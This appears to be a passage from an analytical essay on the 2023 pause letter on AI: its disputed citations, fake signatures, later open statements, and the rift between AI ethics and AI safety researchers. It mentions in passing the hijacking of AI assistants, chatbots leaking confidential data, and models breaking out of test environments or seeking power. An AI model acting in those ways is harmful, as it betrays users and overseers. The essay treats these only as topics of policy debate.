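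The experts consulted might also have caught the problem, but neither of the two named in the FAQ comes from the community that produced "Stochastic Parrots", and there is no record of whether they looked closely at the footnote.

### False names and a false claim

Before the embargo lifted, the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were at the top of the list of signatories, according to Gorrell. Altman's was especially surprising because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop work on its next model. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and "tightened our vetting process". Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted, and the rapper Ja Rule's name appeared too.

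Vice reported that other pranksters had signed as the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute stopped displaying new signatures so that it could catch up on its checks. It said it had directly verified the names near the top and promised in its FAQ that these were now all genuine.

The drafters also made a factual mistake. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted a version of the letter that asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company was not training GPT-5. The final letter omits the phrase, and on the evening of 29 March Wired added a note that an earlier draft had contained an error.

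At an MIT event in April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 "and won't for some time", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The institute had already corrected the letter's claim that it was. Altman also complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

If hundreds of people had signed by the time Wired received its copy, the institute probably changed the wording of the letter's main request after they signed. Probably few of them minded, since the request still covered any model more powerful than GPT-4.

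The Future of Life Institute did not change the footnote. Both disputed papers were still cited in the PDF it made on 5 May 2023, five weeks after their authors had objected, and on its website in August 2026. The web page has instructions for reporting a signature added in error, but no note about the authors' objections.

Thousands of people signed the letter, which is a reasonable argument for leaving its text unchanged, but the institute could have added a dated note below it.

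If citing Bender means claiming that she endorses the letter's opening sentence, as Tegmark's view implies, then her name in the footnote works rather like a signature under that sentence, and one she never agreed to give. This is awkward for the institute, which removed Altman's false signature when it learned that he had not signed but left Bender's name in place. On the more usual view, citing a source means claiming only that it contains evidence, so the citation is not like a signature.

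### What the early signatories had agreed to

Struckman and Kupiec suspected that many of the experts who signed the letter had reservations, and set out to ask them. By 31 March the institute counted over 1,500 professors among the signatories. People who read the letter in the news could easily have assumed that all the experts listed supported the text.

The study was coursework for an MIT class. The students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Of the 143 people they emailed, 37 took part, 21 of them in person and the rest by questionnaire. The interviewees approved how the study represented them, which makes the quotations fairly trustworthy, though some people may have toned theirs down.

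The sample provides little evidence about signatories in general. The students admitted to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". By design, the sample excluded anyone who read the letter and refused to sign. The quarter who replied may also differ from the rest. Signatories with doubts might have been keener than most to explain why they had signed a letter that had become notorious, which would make reservations look more common than they were.

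All the interviewees agreed with the letter to some extent and thought it valuable, but few said they had signed because they agreed with all or even most of it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the text and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

Other signatories were much further from agreeing with the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both its request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line", yet the institute lists him among its selected prominent signatories. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

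Their reasons for signing mostly had little to do with the letter's details. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Baeza-Yates correctly expected the famous names to attract public attention.

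Many signatories also worried more about present harms than about extinction. Winfield, a prominent signatory, was angry about the low pay of online content moderators and the lack of psychological support for those who have to look at disturbing material all day. Gebru and colleagues accused the letter's drafters of neglecting a very similar harm.

Reporters also heard similar reservations from signatories without seeking them out. Peter Stone of the University of Texas told Wired that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He signed because he thought people needed more experience with existing models before companies raced to build the next one. Ken Holstein, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the institute to remove his name a day after he signed.

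People who sign a petition usually mean that they would rather it succeeded than failed, and few petitions would collect many names if everyone had to agree with every line. It would therefore be unfair to call people dishonest for signing the letter without agreeing with all of it. But their signatures should be treated as support for its general aim, not as thousands of separate checks on its contents.

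Struckman and Kupiec did not ask who had checked the sources, and none of the 20 items in their longer questionnaire mentions the footnotes. Still, someone who signs despite disagreeing with almost every line has no reason to look up the paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and someone who hasn't finished the letter is unlikely to have reached the references. Signatories could reasonably have assumed that the institute had checked the sources, and readers could have assumed that 1,500 professors had. Only the staff who wrote the sentence had a clear duty to compare it with its sources.

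### Four later statements

Campaigners have since published several shorter statements about advanced AI. The best known is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence names extinction as the risk but includes no claims about research findings or specific policy proposals.

In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety said it "hosts" the statement, but it did not name an individual drafter. It verified signatories by email or personal contact.

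Meyer (2023) noted in Fortune that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement, including Altman, who had criticised the earlier letter six weeks before. The shorter text probably helped, and so did its content, since the head of an AI company can agree that extinction would be bad and that people should work to prevent it without having to stop anything.

The Future of Life Institute later published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which it dates to 22 September 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely. It has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter.

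In the 2023 pause letter, the drafters presented danger as something research had already shown. Their 2025 statement instead called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it would be safe. This shifts the burden of proof to developers, so the statement does not need a list of studies that demonstrate harm. The drafters still need to persuade people that the burden belongs there, and somebody would have to judge when scientists had reached a consensus.

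The pause letter's drafters made the same argument, writing that developers should not build powerful systems until there was good reason to expect them to be beneficial. They could have opened with that principle, which did not need a footnote.

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute added the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* to its open letters. The institute calls it the demand of "a broad coalition", a description that does not identify who wrote it. The summary on the institute's website presents a choice between AI that replaces people and concentrates power in unaccountable institutions, and trustworthy AI that "amplifies human potential". Much of the summary concerns who holds power, the subject of Bender's main complaint about the 2023 letter's omissions, but it cites no research on that subject either.

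The Future of Life Institute now says that everyone whose name it publishes on an open letter must confirm an email address. It then filters the names for spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews them. It marks a signature as "verified" only after a further step, such as contacting the person directly or finding a public declaration that they signed. The FAQ about the pause letter describes no comparable procedure for checking sources.

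Technology workers published the most recent of the four statements, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development. All of its first 1,134 signatories worked at companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories.

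The table compares the five on the points that caused trouble in 2023.

| Statement | Published by | Research cited | Checks on signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Twelve works for the opening sentence, two more on GPT-4 | Direct contact with prominent signatories; stricter checks after false names appeared |
| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | None | Email confirmation or personal contact |
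| *Statement on Superintelligence*, September 2025 | Future of Life Institute | None in the call for a ban | Presumably the institute's current procedure |
| *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute | None in the institute's summary | Presumably the institute's current procedure |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | None | Signatories described as verified, method unclear |

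The 2026 statement had 1,273 "verified signatories" two days after publication, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). Outsiders cannot always check the names of verified signatories. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers had preferred to list him by his pseudonym.

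The Center for AI Safety said it kept its statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and brevity would make this easier. It also wanted experts who took the risks seriously to see how many others did. Neither aim requires a list of references. No drafter of the later statements appears to have said that the pause letter's footnote led them to stop citing people.

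### The case for citing nothing

The extinction statement cited no sources, so it could not misrepresent any. It did not mention Dori-Hacohen, who expressed her agreement by choosing to sign it.

Readers are also less likely to mistake the statement for a summary of research, because calling the reduction of extinction risk "a global priority" is plainly a judgement. The statement is only 22 words long, so the people who signed it almost certainly read all of it.

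Drafters can gain supporters because people can agree on a request while disagreeing about the reasons for it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this was a large part of the appeal of *Pacing the Frontier*. He thought its drafters were clever to ask for the means to slow down later, rather than for a slowdown now, and to avoid spelling out the full danger. People could sign without accepting any particular view of how AI might go wrong. He thought the letter was about as strong as it could be while still attracting so many important names.

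Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had signed the pause letter, thought the drafters had conceded too much to get those signatures. He argued that readers would take the phrase "emerging risks" to mean problems like models that break out of their test environments and attack other companies, while signatories could privately mean machines that wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous "on purpose", and defended it.

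Soares had identified a version of the pause letter's problem that doesn't depend on citations. Readers in 2023 could wrongly conclude that Bender and Bostrom feared the same thing because both appeared in the letter's sources, and readers in 2026 could make the same mistake about two people who signed the same statement. The later problem is milder because the signatories chose to be listed and can explain themselves, but readers still can't learn from the list what any of them expects to happen.

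Because the statement cites no research, it also depends more heavily on who signed it. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety says that its coalition is "establishing" the risk of extinction as one of the world's most important problems, which is a strong claim to rest on signatures. The Center introduces some signatories as writers of standard textbooks and two as the most cited computer scientists.

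Someone who has spent decades building AI systems is better placed than most to judge what they may soon be able to do. But extinction also depends on politics, biology and how societies respond to a crisis, and writing a good machine learning textbook does little to prepare someone to judge those.

Signatures are better evidence for *Pacing the Frontier* than for the pause letter, because one of its main claims is about the signatories' own employers. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The pause letter's drafters had to cite news stories to show what laboratories thought. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both companies have endorsed it.

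They could still be wrong about how close they are, and a company may gain from sounding close. The signatories are also a minority. On the first day, the researcher Andrew Trask counted 1,095 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, about 4% of the companies' staff, based on numbers he found on LinkedIn. Most of their colleagues may not have seen the letter yet, but the list cannot show what they think.

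In its endorsement, Anthropic cited its own research on AI that improves itself, published the month before, as pointing to the need for such tools. This was much safer than the pause letter's footnote, because Anthropic was describing its own findings and nobody had to guess whether the authors agreed. However, this evidence is not independent, and an outside critic can give evidence that a company does not want to publish.

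The main drawback of citing nothing is that doubtful readers have no argument to examine. Someone who suspected that the pause letter's opening sentence was exaggerated could open Carlsmith's report, find his six premises and decide which one to reject. The extinction statement cites nothing, so readers who doubt it learn only that many eminent people disagree with them. Citing nothing also gives critics less to point to, and in this respect even a flawed citation is better than none, provided somebody corrects it. Bender and Gebru could identify a specific misuse of their work because the drafters had listed it.

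Drafters can avoid most of these problems by separating the request from the evidence. People would sign a short statement, and a second document, with named compilers, would match each source to a specific claim. The compilers could then fix a bad citation without changing what others had signed, and signatories would not appear to vouch for references they had never read.

On 12 April 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its policy recommendations as a separate paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, and linked to it from the letter. It could have moved the twelve cited works into a similar paper and addressed the objections there. Fewer people would have read the sources in a separate document, but Struckman and Kupiec's interviews suggest that few signatories read them in the letter.

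## Relations between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

A short correction to the Future of Life Institute's footnote would not have ended the argument, because some AI ethics researchers already thought that organisations like the institute drew attention away from the people AI was harming. When the institute cited their work in a letter about "nonhuman minds", it seemed to be using their research to do this.

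### Before March 2023

AI safety and AI ethics research have different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Bostrom and to a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned worries about future machines into technical problems. They trace AI ethics to applied ethics and the social study of technology. Suppose a company's software keeps rejecting women for jobs. On their account, a safety researcher would tend to say that the developers had given it the wrong goal, while an ethics researcher would look for past discrimination in the data and ask whose interests the goal served.

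The complaint about distraction is also older than the letter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to at least 2016, when Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in *Nature* about a "blind spot" in AI research. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* describes similar worries among experts interviewed before the letter came out. One praised the "wonderful stories" in the books by Tegmark and Bostrom, both of which the letter later cited, but doubted that the easiest risk to talk about was the greatest.

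Some of the history between the two groups was personal, since Gebru and Mitchell had left Google in a dispute over "Stochastic Parrots". Other researchers had tried to connect the two fields. The letter cited one such attempt, a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and one of the two objected to the way it was cited.

### The charge against longtermists

Gebru objected to the footnote, and the joint statement of 31 March criticised longtermism. Together these objections make a stronger charge than either does alone. On this argument, when an organisation concerned with the far future cites ethics researchers' work on harms that anyone can check, its own speculation seems to rest on the same kind of evidence. The public then discusses the speculation and forgets the people in the original research.

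Whatever its drafters intended, the letter fits the first half of this account fairly well because it cites both AI ethics and AI safety research in one footnote. The second half is a claim about public attention and can't be checked by reading the letter.

In the statement, Gebru and colleagues called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms. They also noted that the letter's drafters had listed eugenics in a later footnote as an example of something with "potentially catastrophic" effects, and pointed out that eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people since the nineteenth century. The slip was small, but it helps explain the anger, because the drafters had described something done to real people as if it were only a possible danger.

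Other critics objected to the letter's effect on policy. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that it "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*). In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to their editorial.

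Researchers who did not campaign for either side sometimes agreed with Bender. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, did so in AIhub's *AI risks, pause letters and the ensuing discourse* (2023). He compared the pause letter and the later extinction statement to politicians' fundraising letters, because donors who worry about existential threats fund the organisations behind both. He thought signatories like Bengio were sincere but might be "exploited". Sanmay Das of George Mason University also doubted that AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, but said that seeing people he respected sign such statements made him question himself.

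Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later extended the charge from the institute to the whole pursuit of AGI. They coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises, argues that the goal of building AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that this tradition's discriminatory attitudes survive among people who build AGI, and that these people talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability.

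Torres had already applied part of this argument to the letter in Popular Science, saying that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, companies had started building it, and the same people were now frightened by the speed. The claim has some merit, since Musk had co-founded OpenAI.

But where an idea came from does not determine whether it is true. Someone could accept Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking machines without having heard of any of the seven movements. The acronym also groups people who want to build AGI as fast as possible with people who want to prevent it. Torres has defended this grouping by arguing that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. That may be true of the distant future, but the two groups often want opposite things from regulation.

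### A present harm for each future one

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made a more practical objection in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the letter's drafters that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought the drafters had focused on the wrong version of each.

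| Risk in the letter | What they thought it overlooked |
|---|---|
| Machines flood information channels with propaganda | People rely on careless automated text. The news site CNET found errors in 41 of 77 articles drafted with such a tool. |
| Machines take all the jobs | Companies use artists' work without paying, and paid workers under $2 an hour to filter toxic content for ChatGPT. |
| People lose control of civilisation | Existing chatbots leak confidential details, and attackers could hijack assistants built on them. |

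Narayanan and Kapoor argued that producing disinformation is easy and spreading it is the hard part. They also thought a pause was the wrong remedy because it treated AI like nuclear weapons, which are expensive and hard to copy. Language models were getting cheaper, and a small one already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred rules like those for product safety, which could differ between search engines and medical software, and suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

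The critics' contrast between speculative and real harms is not clear-cut. The letter's drafters had warned of "propaganda and untruth", which covers CNET's errors, and the hijacking of AI assistants was still a prediction in 2023. A better distinction is whether a harm requires more capable models. All three of the critics' examples could happen with existing ones. The critics also dismissed GPT-4's results on human exams as a poor guide to its usefulness. That was a fair point about exams, but it has become a much weaker reason to doubt what AI can do.

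Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan did not deny that people should think about the long term, but they wrote that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks. They gave no figures for either claim. By 2025 they were describing AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, which they said was "not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

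Two of the drafters' sharpest critics recommended "Stochastic Parrots" and the Weidinger report in their reading list, and the drafters cited both in the letter's footnote.

### The replies

The Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It said it had supported efforts to address present harms, including the EU's AI Act, a risk management framework from an American standards agency, and action by the Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. Myers West had asked for this last kind of enforcement.

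The FAQ's answer works well against the claim that the institute did not care about present harms. It works less well against the charge of distraction, because two compatible concerns can still compete for lawmakers' time. The FAQ also doesn't state how much money or effort the institute had put into each.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who signed the letter, replied in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many signatories were "worried at least as much about short-term risk". He did not think language models were close to AGI, and he accepted the criticism that the letter contained hype. He asked people to judge the letter by its contents instead of its sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, since most signatories had nothing to do with the institute. He and Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, were not natural allies and had argued publicly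 in 2019.

Among present harms, he stressed misinformation. Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reported his fear that digital manipulation would make the 2024 election a "train wreck". He was more worried about widely used "mediocre AI" than about machines that improve themselves beyond human control, according to NPR's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

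Marcus's signature is good evidence against treating the letter as purely longtermist, and the MIT students' interviews with signatories support the same conclusion. But his reasons don't fit the proposal well, because a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have left all the mediocre ones running. He later wrote in Communications of the ACM that he had wanted to slow down and move research towards trustworthy systems, which is closer to what the drafters asked for.

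Other replies addressed the argument itself. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper whose many authors include Russell, says that the choice between present and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or", because the two kinds of risk often share causes and solutions. An outside audit, for example, could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Shared solutions give the two communities a reason to work together, but not on remedies that serve only one of them, such as paying artists.

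Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took the distraction argument apart. One version of it has three steps:

1. Hype about AI and investment in it have grown.
2. Talk of existential risk caused this growth.
3. The growth draws attention away from present harms.

They questioned the last two steps in particular. They suggested that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that the investment then made people worry more about existential risk. They also doubted that more hype must mean less attention to present harms. Their questions do not refute the charge, but they show that critics had asserted much of it without evidence.

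### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the charge. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

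Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were and how serious they would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. "Clear" here means that a result was still significant after they corrected for this.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
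|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, not clear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not clear |

Hoes and Gilardi wrote that they found no "consistent evidence" that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, which describes the results better than their paper's title does. Distraction should have lowered the ratings for immediate harm, but only one fell, and the fall did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

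The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. They provide much less evidence about institutions. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but an editor has limited front-page space and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses a similar reservation and calls the question of distraction "contested". Participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage.

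Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" Some readers on the safety side went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Its author still took offence at Hoes for summarising existential worries on Twitter as "sci-fi doom", even though the finding favoured the safety side.

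Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Safety campaigners who talk more about present harms as a result may end up working with ethics researchers, but they may also do what Gebru and colleagues suspected and use those harms to win support for another cause.

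### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied whether researchers in the two fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They sorted the authors by the keywords in their papers. Among those with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The two groups of specialists are similar in size, so random pairing would have put the figure near 50%.

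The headline figure, that 83% of collaborations stay inside one field, seems to leave out many researchers. Roytburg and Miller labelled 51% of the 4,564 authors "mixed" because they had keywords from both fields. They reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed inside the field. For every collaboration between the fields, those rates imply about 2.8 inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics, so 4.9 in every 5.9, or 83%, stay inside a field. This calculation has no separate place for mixed authors, so it must have either dropped them or assigned them to a side. By this measure, the typical repeat author in this literature has written about both subjects, and the gap is between those who specialise in one or the other.

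Roytburg and Miller also called the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. Most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide, since the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Their better evidence is that chains of up to five co-authorships connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with random labels.

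They also cite "Stochastic Parrots" for a critique of longtermism, which the paper doesn't discuss, a mistake much like the letter's. They count "broad support" for the proposed pause as a sign that the two communities agree, although the paper's listed authors had publicly criticised the letter.

AI safety research covers much more than existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search they ran in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which are messy or unusual data that can make systems fail. They argue that equating safety with existential risk excludes researchers who do such work and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

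Their method favoured this result somewhat. They searched for words beginning with "robust", which was bound to turn up a lot of engineering research, and left out the online forums where much discussion of existential risk takes place. But they are right that many people who publish on AI safety have no obvious connection to the Future of Life Institute or its priorities.

Neither study measured trust. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere", which is useful testimony from people who work in the field, but their review counted research topics and did not examine relationships between researchers. Co-authorship is also an imperfect sign of trust, since researchers who respect each other may need different collaborators.

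Neither study can show whether the letter made relations worse. Roytburg and Miller pooled all their years of data when they measured collaboration, so their results can't show a change after the letter. Even a drop after March 2023 would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out only four months earlier and changed what both fields worked on. A good test would have been to survey the same researchers about each other before and after the letter. Nobody appears to have done that, so the claim that the letter damaged trust is plausible but lacks sound evidence.

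### Working together since 2023

In October 2023, campaigners sent the US Congress two letters eight days apart. In the first, Human Rights Watch and 86 other groups asked lawmakers to focus on the current effects of AI and to consult the communities it affects, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023). The Future of Life Institute wrote the second with Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people.

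*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, rejected the "false choice" between present harms and future threats. It proposed requiring a federal licence for developers of general-purpose AI and of narrower systems with high-risk uses. Independent evaluators would check for bias and manipulation as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe, and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

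In their joint letter, Encode Justice and the institute address several complaints about the pause letter. They mention algorithmic bias, which the pause letter did not, and ask Congress to hear more from civil society and less from industry. However, Encode Justice is a campaign group, so its partnership with the institute shows little about relations between researchers. Critics also feared that rules such as licensing would protect the largest companies, as Dietterich had mentioned that summer.

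A much larger coalition formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to AFP, Tegmark helped coordinate the declaration, which has 34 principles. They include the ban on superintelligence that the institute called for in its 2025 statement, and several measures that Gebru and colleagues asked for in 2023, such as labels on synthetic media and legal liability for developers. One principle requires companies to describe their systems' abilities honestly, which was the point of Bender's complaint about hype.

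In 2023 Gebru and colleagues accused the institute of sharing a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans". The institute has since endorsed a document that rejects much the same vision and whose preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity.

The endorsers include Bengio, Russell, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions. They also include Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who in 2023 was a well-known critic of talk about existential risk. Her endorsement is perhaps the best single sign that relations have improved, though endorsers could have reservations. One organisation, the Project Liberty Institute, had its reservations printed beside its name.

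The debate is less clearly split into two opposing camps than it was. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, endorsed the same declaration as Whittaker and the Progressive Democrats of America. Dislike of the AI companies seems to have united them more than any agreement about which harms matter most.

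The declaration's principles do not mention discrimination, the environmental cost of AI or the pay of the people who filter its outputs. These are among the main subjects of "Stochastic Parrots" and its authors' 2023 statement. In October 2023, Encode Justice and the institute put algorithmic bias first in their list of present harms, but this broader coalition's text omits it.
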